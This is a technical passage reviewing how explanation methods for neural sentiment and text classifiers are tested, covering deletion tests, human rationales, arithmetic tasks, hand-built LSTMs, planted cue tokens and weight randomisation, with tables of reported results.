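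The five classes in SST range from very negative to very positive, so a network trained on them may track intensity as well as polarity. If so, "okay" could have positive relevance for "neutral" even though it expresses neither praise nor criticism, and a word's relevance score for "very positive" would combine its polarity and intensity in one number.

Simple word counts predicted the number of dimensions. Aitken and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in the texts of each class and looked for the main patterns in the table of counts. For star ratings, two patterns explained more than 95% of the variation. The number of dimensions also depends on training, since a strong penalty on large weights can reduce it and a weak one can increase it.

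Some recurrent text classifiers have a few separate stable points instead of a continuous line or surface of fixed points. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied the method to networks that sort spoken requests by purpose, such as playing music or rating a book. The earlier result predicts six dimensions for seven classes, but the networks often used fewer, such as four in a GRU and five in an LSTM of the same size. The configurations listed had three to five stable points, along with saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others.

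A second dataset, of airline enquiries, showed how a GRU can fail on rare classes. The GRU classified 93.7% of the enquiries correctly but none of those about meals, for which it had seen only six training examples. Its final states for most rare classes were crowded into one region. Enquiries about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct group, but the output weights for that class pointed in the wrong direction, so the GRU recognised only a quarter of them. That class had only eight test examples, so the result is an illustration more than a measurement. A sentiment classifier could fail on a rare class in either way, and a heatmap of one review would not show which.

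### What the line adds to word scores

Multiplying a word's push along the slowest direction by the output weights gives an approximate word score:

$$R_t \approx (w^{\top} r_1)\,\big(\ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x_t\big)$$

This score is gradient times input, except that it takes the derivatives at a fixed point with zero input instead of on the actual text, and it keeps only the slowest direction. Because $\lambda_1$ is close to 1, the score hardly depends on the word's position.

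The account therefore predicts which early words keep their influence. The eigenvalues describe fading by direction and include the whole update, whereas a product of forget gates describes it one memory cell at a time. "Tedious" at the start of a long review should keep most of its influence, because it pushes the state along the line. "Not" loses its direct influence within about ten words, and after that it matters only because it changed the effect of the words just after it. If a heatmap of such a network gives almost no relevance to strong opening words, the method that produced the heatmap is probably at fault.

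The type of fixed point also affects which explanation methods will work. On a line attractor, a small change to an early state persists to the end, so the gradient does too. With a few separate stable points, the state settles at one of them and small changes die out, as in the one-unit network. Occlusion should also work better on a line attractor than in the two-word example. Replacing a word with a zero vector leaves a state on the line almost unchanged, so the occlusion score reflects the loss of the word more than the effect of the zero vector.

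The approximate score cannot replace a method that explains a particular prediction, because it gives "good" the same value in "good" and "not good". Choosing a state off the line corrects this but doesn't determine how to divide the credit between the two words. Over a full review, the linear approximation also drifts so far from the real network that its word scores don't add up to the actual score.

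The evidence is also limited to fairly simple networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied only networks that read in one direction. They expect the backward half of a bidirectional network to have modifiers that act on the preceding text, but did not test this. Most of the experiments on LRP, however, used a bidirectional classifier. The networks whose fixed points or final states Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe in detail have at most 64 hidden units, and they leave transformers to future work. A transformer does not apply a single update from word to word, so one cannot look for fixed points in the same way.

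## Testing explanations by deleting words and by human judgement

Analyzing fixed points can suggest that a heatmap is wrong, but it can't give the correct score for each word in a review. Nobody knows the correct scores, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. One way is to delete the words with the most extreme scores and measure how the network's predictions change. Another is to compare the scores with an outside reference, such as the weights of a simpler classifier or the words that people mark as important.

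### The deletion test

If a network relied on a word, removing the word should affect its prediction. Arras and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2017, following experiments in image recognition that alter the most relevant pixels first. They used the 1,849 SST test sentences with at least ten words:

1. Compute the relevance of every word in the intact sentence, with the correct class as the target.
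2. If the network classified the sentence correctly, delete the word with the highest relevance, then the one with the next highest, and so on.
3. If the network misclassified the sentence, delete the words with the lowest relevance first. For a signed method, these should be the words that count most strongly against the correct class.
4. After each deletion, run the network again and record its accuracy.
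5. Repeat the test with a random choice of words.

Accuracy starts at 100% for correctly classified sentences, so it can only fall, and at 0% for misclassified ones, so it can only rise. Even random deletions therefore have some effect in the expected direction, and a useful method has to change accuracy more than they do.

In 2017 the test zeroed up to five word vectors per sentence. LRP with the signal-take-all rule changed accuracy more than squared gradients or random deletion did, in both groups of sentences. In 2019 Arras and colleagues compared more methods. This time they took out up to three words, joined the remaining text, and put the results on a common scale:

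$$\text{result} = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average change in accuracy. Random deletion gets 0 and occlusion based on probabilities gets 100, by definition.

| Method | Deleting the most relevant words | Deleting the least relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (change in probability) | 100 | 100 |
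| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (change in score) | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations were below 16 for the most relevant words and below 5 for the least relevant ones. The test therefore can't rank the top four methods by how well they find words that support the correct class, but it does distinguish between the LRP rules, of which only signal-take-all does clearly better than chance.

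Finding the words behind a mistake is harder. Even the better methods do only about half as well as probability-based occlusion, partly because they explain only the correct class's score. Suppose that deleting a word raises the correct class's score by 1 but the wrongly predicted class's score by 2. Such a method would select the word for deletion, although deleting it makes the mistake worse. A probability depends on the scores of all the classes, which is why, according to Arras and colleagues, occlusion does better with probabilities than with scores. LRP could perhaps close some of the gap by starting from the difference between two class scores instead of from one score.

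Squared gradients do worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences because they have no sign. The words with the lowest values are mostly function words, and deleting these changes almost nothing. Random deletion sometimes removes a word that pushed the network towards the wrong class, which corrects a few predictions. Such a word may well have a large gradient, and ranking by squared gradients would then put it among the last to delete.

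### What the ranking leaves out

The deletion test uses only the ranking of the words by score. In the two-word example, every signed method scored "charming" between 0.05 and 0.40 and "tedious" between −1.02 and −0.60. They would all delete the same word first and so get the same result, even though their scores for "charming" differ by up to a factor of eight.

In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues distinguish selectivity from fidelity. A method is selective if it gets the sign and order of the relevance scores right, and faithful if it also gets their sizes right. Deleting words tests selectivity. To test fidelity, they use arithmetic tasks, where the correct scores are known.

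The test also favours occlusion, which computes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Arras and colleagues chose probability-based occlusion as their reference for this reason, so its result of 100 does not show that it gives the best explanations. The results for LRP and CD are more informative because neither method deletes words.

100 is not an upper limit either. Occlusion removes only one word at a time, so it can miss two words that are each enough for the prediction. The test removes up to three words together, so a method that ranked both at the top could change more predictions than occlusion does.

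*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a similar concern about Value Zeroing, a method for transformers that zeroes parts of the input. In theory, Value Zeroing should be the best possible method in any deletion test that records the change in probability. The paper instead deletes 5% of the text at a time and counts how often the predicted label changes. This may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage, since a fall in probability doesn't always change the label. The experiments on SST already had some of this protection because they measured accuracy, which also depends only on the label.

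### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deleting words shows whether the network needed them, but not whether they would have been enough without the rest of the text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, measure the two properties separately. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects from a text $x$, and let $P$ be the probability of the class that the network originally predicted:

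$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{comprehensiveness} &= P(x) - P(x \text{ without } r)\\
\text{sufficiency} &= P(x) - P(r \text{ alone})
\end{aligned}
$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means deleting the selected words weakens the prediction. For sufficiency, low values are good, since they mean the selected words alone give nearly the same prediction.

Suppose a network gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. If the probability falls to 0.85 when "tedious" is deleted and to 0.88 when only "tedious" is kept, the word has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.02. The word is enough for the prediction but not necessary, perhaps because the review also contains "dull". If so, selecting both words should raise comprehensiveness.

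Most methods score every word rather than select a set, so someone has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, which makes the measures less dependent on one arbitrary choice. But it also means running the network on inputs with up to half of the text missing, or up to 99% for sufficiency, which are far stranger than an SST sentence with three words missing.

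### Confident predictions from nonsense

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly networks can behave on inputs with words deleted. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word, as measured by gradient times input, as long as the prediction stays the same. If the importance scores are right, the remaining words should be the ones that matter.

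They tried it on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding how two sentences are logically related, and answering questions about a picture. In one example, the network had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about the inventor. Reducing the question to the single word "did" left the answer unchanged and raised the network's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the three tasks, the shortest versions that kept the prediction the same averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words.

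With the reduced inputs, people's score on the questions about passages fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100, and their accuracy on the questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%. Crowd workers were nearly evenly divided when choosing between a reduced input and one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The networks were never trained to be unsure about meaningless text, so a confident output after a deletion doesn't mean that the remaining words justify it. By the sufficiency measure, "did" would be an excellent explanation of the answer about Tesla. The network may well need nothing more from the question, but that doesn't mean it relied on "did" when it was given the whole question.

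They also found that importance scores can change drastically after a small deletion. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing the word ranked least important turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important. The deletion test on SST ranks all the words only once, in the intact sentence, so by the third deletion the ranking may no longer describe how the network uses the remaining words.

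To remedy this, they trained the networks further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, while the average length of the reduced questions about passages rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words.

None of the three tasks was sentiment analysis, where predicting from the few words left after deletion is more reasonable. The word "tedious" alone is still a negative review, whereas a one-word question has no sensible answer. A network trained on SST's labelled phrases has also seen short inputs during training.

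### Training the network on incomplete text

The out-of-distribution objection to occlusion also applies to deletion tests, since accuracy may drop because the input is unfamiliar and not because a word is missing. Hase and colleagues find this version of the objection too weak, because the deletion certainly caused the drop in any given trained network. They argue instead that a network's response to such inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

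They illustrate this with a network that learns the sentiment of single words. An explanation method scores each word by replacing it with a mask token, so every score depends on the network's output for that token, which never occurred in the training data. Tests that evaluate explanations by masking words have the same flaw.

Hase and colleagues removed random words in different ways and compared the loss of accuracy to measure how unfamiliar each kind of deletion is to a model. They trained ten copies each of the transformers BERT and RoBERTa on the two-class version of SST, and did the same for a dataset of sentence pairs. For BERT on SST, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using a mask token did. For RoBERTa, cutting the words out lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than preventing the network from attending to them did.

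Their solution, counterfactual training, adds a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random and the original label kept. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average. It made the networks up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts and nearly eliminated the differences between kinds of deletion.

Explanations then scored worse on the usual measures. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness score of any method fell from 73 to 48 points. Hase and colleagues explain that inputs unlike a network's training data can more easily push its confidence close to 0 or 1. Explanations for ordinary networks may therefore score well partly because those networks react erratically to incomplete text.

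Their experiments also show how much a method gains by optimising the test's own measure. A random search that tried many selections of words and kept the one with the best sufficiency beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a text, and was the best of the methods that score single words. Hase and colleagues recommend producing explanations with a more efficient search, provided that the network has had counterfactual training. This treats the measure as the definition of a good explanation, so anyone who doubts that definition can object to the search for the same reason as to occlusion.

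It is unclear how much these problems affect the ranking of methods on SST. The classifier was an LSTM, and the test deleted at most three words from sentences of at least ten. Zeroing the words instead of removing them made little difference, so the deletion method mattered less than it did for BERT. But Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened sentences may be partly ungrammatical, and the LSTM had no counterfactual training.

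### Checks on the test itself

An explanation method may do poorly in a test because the method is flawed or because the test is. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this with pairs of sentences from the two-class SST. The first sentence in each pair contains exactly one word from a list of sentiment words, and the second is the same sentence without that word, so no other strong word can keep the sentiment unchanged. Deleting a positive word should lower the score for "positive" relative to "negative", so a test that detects no effect is too insensitive.

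The paper applies this check to features inside a language model, not to word scores. The same pairs would also suit a recurrent classifier. But the word list reflects human opinions about sentiment, so one would have to confirm that a pair changes the network's output before using it to judge an explanation.

Another difficulty is comparing texts on which the network is more or less confident. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, rescales every deletion curve to run from 1 for the intact input to 0 for the fully altered one:

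$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}$$

Here $f_j$ is the output after removing $j$ groups of words, and $K$ is the number of groups. A matching curve starts from the fully altered input and restores the most important words first.

The minimum prevents the curve from rising again after it has fallen, which would discard useful information in sentiment analysis. The paper orders words by the absolute size of their scores, so the words it deletes early could include strong evidence against the predicted class. Deleting such a word should raise the curve, and the rise would confirm that the word's negative sign was right.

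### Comparison with a linear classifier

Murdoch and colleagues tested word scores without altering the text, by comparing them with the weights of a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up one weight per word. They argue that people generally treat such weights as the gold standard for interpretability when the classifier is accurate enough, and that ranking words by weight orders them sensibly by sentiment. On SST, the logistic regression classified 83.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 87.2% for the LSTM. On Yelp, where the logistic regression also used short word sequences, the figures were 94.3% and 95.4%.

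The table gives the correlation between each method's word scores and the weights:

| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Occlusion (change in log probability) | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

CD ranks first on SST but second on Yelp, behind cell decomposition. The order also differs from the deletion test, where occlusion did at least as well as CD. The two studies used different networks, but one would expect this kind of disagreement because a logistic regression gives "good" the same weight in "good" and "not good". Occlusion scores the word by its effect in a particular sentence, and every sentence where that effect is unusual lowers the correlation with the regression weights.

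Arras and colleagues objected to this comparison because a linear model ignores word order and context. If the LSTM merely counted words, agreement with the linear model's weights would be good evidence that an explanation is faithful. But the LSTM is more accurate than the linear model, so it must use something besides word counts, and a faithful explanation should differ from the linear weights in the cases where it does. These are also the cases where the LSTM is most worth explaining, so the objection is strongest there.

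### Comparison with words that people mark

In ERASER's film reviews, people marked the passages that support the label. These rationales are fairly consistent. On 96 reviews with two annotators each, agreement beyond chance was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

DeYoung and colleagues compared them with scores for a network that feeds BERT's word representations into a bidirectional LSTM with attention. The network was very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.970. In the table, agreement with people is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words people marked rank above the others.

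| Word scores from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people but is the least comprehensive of the three methods. LIME agrees with people barely more than random scores do, but it is the best on both measures of faithfulness. LIME has an advantage on those measures because it works by altering the text, as they do, but that can't explain why the gradient is more comprehensive than attention.

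A second kind of network in the benchmark shows the gap between agreement with human rationales and faithfulness more clearly. One part selects words from the review, and the other predicts the class from those words alone, so DeYoung and colleagues regard the explanations as faithful by construction. On film reviews, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.914, but the overlap between the selected words and the human rationales had an F1 score of only 0.285. The explanations could still be unfaithful, because the part that selects words processes the whole review. It could predict the class itself and encode that prediction in its choice of words, much like the shortcut that Bai and colleagues described for attention.

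People can also judge explanations by using them to build sentence vectors. Arras and colleagues averaged the word vectors in each SST sentence, weighted by relevance, and plotted the results in two dimensions. LRP gave the most orderly plot, with neutral sentences between the positive and negative ones. However, they calculated the relevances for each sentence's correct class, so the label influenced where the sentence appeared, and the order in the plot can't come entirely from what the network computed.

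### When a sensible explanation is wrong

An explanation method that ignored the network and looked up each word in a dictionary of sentiment words would produce scores that correlate well with the weights of a logistic regression. It would also highlight many of the words that people mark. It would do equally well if the network had learned nothing, because neither the regression weights nor the human marks depend on the network.

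Conversely, a faithful method can score poorly against human judgement when the network makes a mistake. In the "terribly charismatic" review that the LSTM of Du and colleagues misclassified, an annotator would probably mark "charismatic", so an explanation that correctly identified "terribly" as the cause of the error would score lower. Such cases could be common with the five-class SST classifier, which misclassifies more than half of the test sentences.

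The deletion test is less vulnerable because it runs the network. The imaginary dictionary could still do fairly well on correctly classified sentences, where the network often relies on the same words a reader would. It should do worse on misclassified sentences, where it would have to find the words that caused the network's error.

A simpler check, which Arras and colleagues mention but did not run, is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. The dictionary's scores would stay exactly the same, which would show that they do not depend on what the network learned. A method whose scores change meets only a minimal requirement, since the scores could depend on the weights and still misrepresent the prediction.

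## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

For real reviews, nobody knows the correct score for each word. Some researchers therefore design tasks in which they decide in advance which inputs matter, or build networks whose weights they set by hand. An explanation that assigns relevance to other inputs is then wrong, however sensible it looks. But these tasks and networks are artificial, so a method can pass or fail for reasons that don't apply to a trained sentiment classifier.

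### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In 2019 Arras and colleagues tested explanation methods on simple arithmetic. An LSTM reads a sequence in which every step has two entries, a random number and a zero. At two randomly chosen steps, $a$ and the later step $b$, the number is in the second entry. At all other steps it is in the first:

$$x_a = (0, n_a), \qquad x_b = (0, n_b), \qquad x_t = (n_t, 0)\ \text{ for all other } t$$

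The network has to output $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. Step $a$ should therefore get a relevance of $n_a$, step $b$ should get $n_b$ for addition and $-n_b$ for subtraction, and all other steps should get zero. Earlier versions of the addition task used explicit markers, which Arras and colleagues removed because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get.

Each LSTM had one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, so the networks' mistakes can't account for a poor explanation.

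The table gives the average correlation between relevance and the true number at steps $a$ and $b$, and the share of total absolute relevance assigned to these two steps. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Addition: $a$, $b$ | Share | Subtraction: $a$, $b$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0, 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
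| Occlusion | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| CD | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, equal split | 29.0, 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 7.0, 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |

Spreading relevance evenly over the sequence would give the two steps about 15% of the total, so the last two rules did not locate them at all on subtraction.

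Addition doesn't depend on order, so a network can solve it by summing the second entries, as a bag-of-words model would. Swapping the numbers in a subtraction reverses the sign of the answer, so the LSTM has to track their order. Arras and colleagues argue that this makes subtraction the more relevant test for language, where order also affects meaning.

They attribute occlusion's failure to its removal of one of the two numbers. The correlations hint at how the networks may have responded. If a network subtracted any number that appeared alone, its output without $n_b$ would be $-n_a$. Occlusion would then give step $b$ a relevance of

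$$(n_a - n_b) - (-n_a) = 2n_a - n_b,$$

which has a correlation of only −45% with $n_b$. The reported average of −69% lies between this and the ideal −100%, and it varied widely between networks.

Occlusion gave the other 11 or 12 steps about 75% of the relevance. Zeroing one of these steps leaves both numbers in place, so a missing number doesn't explain this, but the range of the numbers may. The addition task used positive and negative numbers, so zero lay in the middle of the range. The subtraction task used only numbers from 0.5 to 1, so a step with two zeros was unlike anything in training. The two tasks therefore differ in the range of their numbers as well as in word order.

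Arras and colleagues attribute CD's poor results to saturated gates, which make its splitting of the activation functions inaccurate. CD's design may also contribute, because its scores for single steps leave out the joint effects of two steps. Subtraction involves such an effect, since the sign of a number depends on whether another number comes before or after it.

Signal-take-all passed both tests, but its results got worse with more memory cells, possibly because the gates stored some of the numbers. According to Arras and colleagues, gates can also do this in the addition task if all the numbers are positive. With a single cell, the signal has to carry the numbers, which suits signal-take-all because it ignores gates.

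They regard the test as necessary but not sufficient. A method that passes may still fail to explain a complex network, but they consider a method that fails on such a tiny LSTM generally less suitable. However, the behaviour of signal-take-all shows that a method may do worse on a larger network. It may also do better, because the tiny LSTM's single cell has to do everything, which may force its gates into more extreme values than those of a larger network.

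### Networks built by hand

Even when the task is known, a trained network may solve it in an unexpected way. Hao (2020) avoided this in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand.

The simplest model decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. It has one memory cell with its gates fixed almost fully open. Each "a" adds 0.46 to the cell and each "b" subtracts 0.46, much as a sentiment classifier might count praise and criticism. A correct explanation should give all letters relevance of about the same size, positive for "a" and negative for "b".

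Gradient times input and integrated gradients met this expectation. Occlusion gave less relevance to the rarer letter. For "aaabb", removing an "a" lowers the score by 0.43, but removing a "b" raises it by only 0.30, because the final $\tanh$ flattens as the cell's value grows.

LRP with signal-take-all gave no relevance to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. In "aabbb", it highlighted only the last letter, because the cell returns to zero after "aabb" and no relevance passes to earlier steps. When Hao opened the gates slightly less, so that the cell didn't return exactly to zero, far fewer of these stretches received no relevance.

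The likely cause is the stabiliser. With Hao's setting of 0.001, a cell with a value of 0.000025 keeps only 2% of its relevance. In a sentiment classifier, some cells could lose relevance in the same way when praise and criticism cancel in the opening, although real cells rarely return so close to zero. Computing LRP through the gradients of a modified network avoids the division, so it should prevent this loss.

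Hao's second task is to detect whether a string contains certain letters in a certain order, such as an "a" with a "b" anywhere after it. Hao built two networks for it. One counts letters and completed pairs. The other moves between a fixed set of states, clearing its cell at every step and carrying the current state forward in the hidden state. The two networks classify every string identically, but their heatmaps differ completely.

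In the counting network, LRP highlighted the "b" in "acb" but not the "a" that made the "b" count, much as signal-take-all missed the moneybag. Occlusion and gradient times input highlighted both letters, but in "aacb" they gave neither "a" any relevance, because either one is enough on its own. In the state-based network, LRP and all the gradient methods except integrated gradients highlighted only the last letter.

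Hao also deleted letters in order of relevance, recomputing the scores after each deletion, until no pair was left. The table gives the average share of the string that had to be deleted, so lower is better. Deletion cannot create an invalid input here, since any string of these letters is allowed.

| Method | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
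| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient alone | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients ranked first on one network and performed close to randomly on the other, although the task, strings and correct answers were the same. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how a network computes its answer, which users of an explanation don't know.

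Judging by the fixed-point studies, trained sentiment networks mostly resemble Hao's counting networks. But negation works differently, so explanation methods that work on counting could still fail on negation.

A fourth network, which predicts closing brackets, was so saturated that all the gradient methods gave zero everywhere. Only LRP reliably highlighted the matching bracket. Of the combinations Hao tried, only gradient times input and integrated gradients on the a-and-b counting task fully matched expectations.

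### Reviews spliced from several sources

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used trained networks and real text but controlled where the evidence came from. They split Yelp reviews into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network classifies such a document as positive, the word that the explanation method scores as most relevant to "positive" should come from a positive review. The method's accuracy in this "pointing game" is the share of documents in which it does.

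They trained five networks: a GRU, an LSTM, a convolutional network, and "quasi-recurrent" versions of the GRU and LSTM, which replace most of the recurrence with convolutions. A second dataset contained newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

The test for word order uses subject-verb agreement. The network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. If the prediction is correct, the subject should have the highest relevance, even when other nouns come between it and the verb.

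The results for the LSTM were:

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion, three words at a time | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
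| Length of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

DeepLIFT works like LRP, and here it also treats the gates as fixed weights, but it explains the difference between the input's score and the score of a baseline input of zero vectors. LIMSSE, which the paper introduces, runs the network on random snippets of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs.

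On Yelp, the length of the gradient did worse than picking a word at random. The same was true for the GRU, where LIMSSE scored highest at 0.94 and the length of the probability's gradient scored lowest at 0.57, against 0.69 for a random word. Random choice does so well because there are only two classes, and the predicted class will often be the one that most of the sentences come from. This makes the better methods harder to tell apart on Yelp than on the newsgroup data.

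Occlusion improved on Yelp when it removed three words at a time instead of one, probably because a review often contains several words that support the same class. It got worse on agreement, since the evidence there is usually a single noun. LIMSSE also did poorly on agreement, hardly better than always choosing the word just before the verb (0.66). Its snippets are too short to link a distant subject to its verb.

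Poerner and colleagues conclude that LRP and DeepLIFT are the most consistent methods. They advise against cell decomposition despite its good results for the LSTM, because it misses information that travels through the hidden state and did less well on other networks.

Poerner and colleagues also acknowledge that the known answer is imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and nearly every review contains neutral ones. A method that correctly identifies praise within a negative review as the reason for a positive prediction gets no credit. In "few if any events in history are", the network may reasonably rely on "few" rather than on the subject. They therefore use the accuracies only to compare methods. The pointing game checks only the top-scoring word, so a method can win with meaningless scores for all the others.

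### Cue words planted in sentiment data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used the two-class version of SST, IMDb reviews and a dataset of toxic comments. They inserted artificial tokens into copies of randomly chosen texts and labelled each copy based only on those tokens. Adding these copies made each dataset 20% larger.

They used three kinds of cue:

- **Single token.** One token means class 0 and another means class 1.
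- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both class tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Two checks showed that the networks used the cues. On a test set in which every text contained a cue, bidirectional LSTMs trained on the extended data classified at least 99.8% of the texts correctly, while LSTMs trained on the original data classified only 50% correctly. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, such tests are important because human rationales can't establish what a model relies on.

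The table gives the share of cue tokens that each method ranked at the top, meaning the top word for single-token cues and the top two words for the other cues. All rows except the last two are for the LSTM, and the integrated gradients rows use the score rather than the probability.

| Method | SST: single, context, order | IMDb: single, context, order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 |
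| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
| BERT: length of the gradient | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 |

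All five LSTM methods looked excellent with a single token. With two tokens, their scores differed, and the ranking depended on the cue. On SST, gradient times input was best for ordered pairs, and integrated gradients with the unknown-word baseline was best for tokens in context. On IMDb, gradient times input fell to 0.35 for tokens in context, below even the score for gradient length.

How well an explanation method works depends as much on the network as on the cue. For the LSTM, the length of the gradient scored lowest in three of the four two-token tests in the table, but for BERT it was almost perfect. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, make its gradients less noisy.

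Small changes in how a method was applied also had large effects. Averaging the signed entries of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced the result for single tokens on SST from 0.95 to 0.28. Explaining the probability instead of the score reduced the result for integrated gradients with a zero baseline from 0.99 to 0.78 on IMDb. However, increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference for the LSTM.

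A method that scores 0.50 on a two-token cue may still be explaining the network correctly. It could be consistently finding one of the tokens, and the checks don't prove that the network uses both. In an ordered pair, the first token alone reveals the label, so a network that ignored the second would still classify the whole cue test set correctly. To discourage networks from relying on one token, Bastings and colleagues also inserted lone tokens into ordinary training texts without changing their labels. They could have checked whether this worked by testing the networks on texts with only one of the tokens.

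All the results come from a single training run, and the comparison leaves out LRP, CD and plain occlusion. *XAI-Units (2025)*, a more recent benchmark of tests with known answers, includes a text task, but it uses fine-tuned large language models instead of recurrent networks. Removing one feature at a time and sampling Shapley values worked best there, although the Shapley values took about ten times as long.

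### Randomising the weights

Randomising a network's weights tests whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2018)* proposes randomising all layers at once, successive layers in a cascade, or a single layer on its own. If the explanation stays the same, it can't help find faults in the trained network.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to four transformers and four text datasets, including SST and IMDb. The researchers compared each trained classifier's explanations with those of an untrained copy and those of a second classifier trained from different random starting weights. For each text, they took the top 25% of words from each explanation and divided the number of shared words by the number that appeared in at least one list.

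For the length of the gradient, the average overlap was 68% between the two trained networks and 69% between a trained and an untrained one. For integrated gradients, the figures were 56% and 50%. Only SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, showed a clear difference, with 65% and 29%.

These figures are weaker evidence against gradients than they seem, because the "untrained" networks kept their pretrained encoders, the large part that turns words into vectors. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the encoder. An encoder that already represents "tedious" differently from "the" could give "tedious" a larger gradient under almost any weights in those layers. An LSTM without such an encoder could behave differently, particularly if the test also randomised its word vectors.

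They also deleted words until the prediction changed, and found that explanations of the untrained networks beat random ones. An untrained network still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words, so this result isn't a fault in the explanations. But it means a good deletion result is not evidence that the network has learned anything sensible about sentiment.

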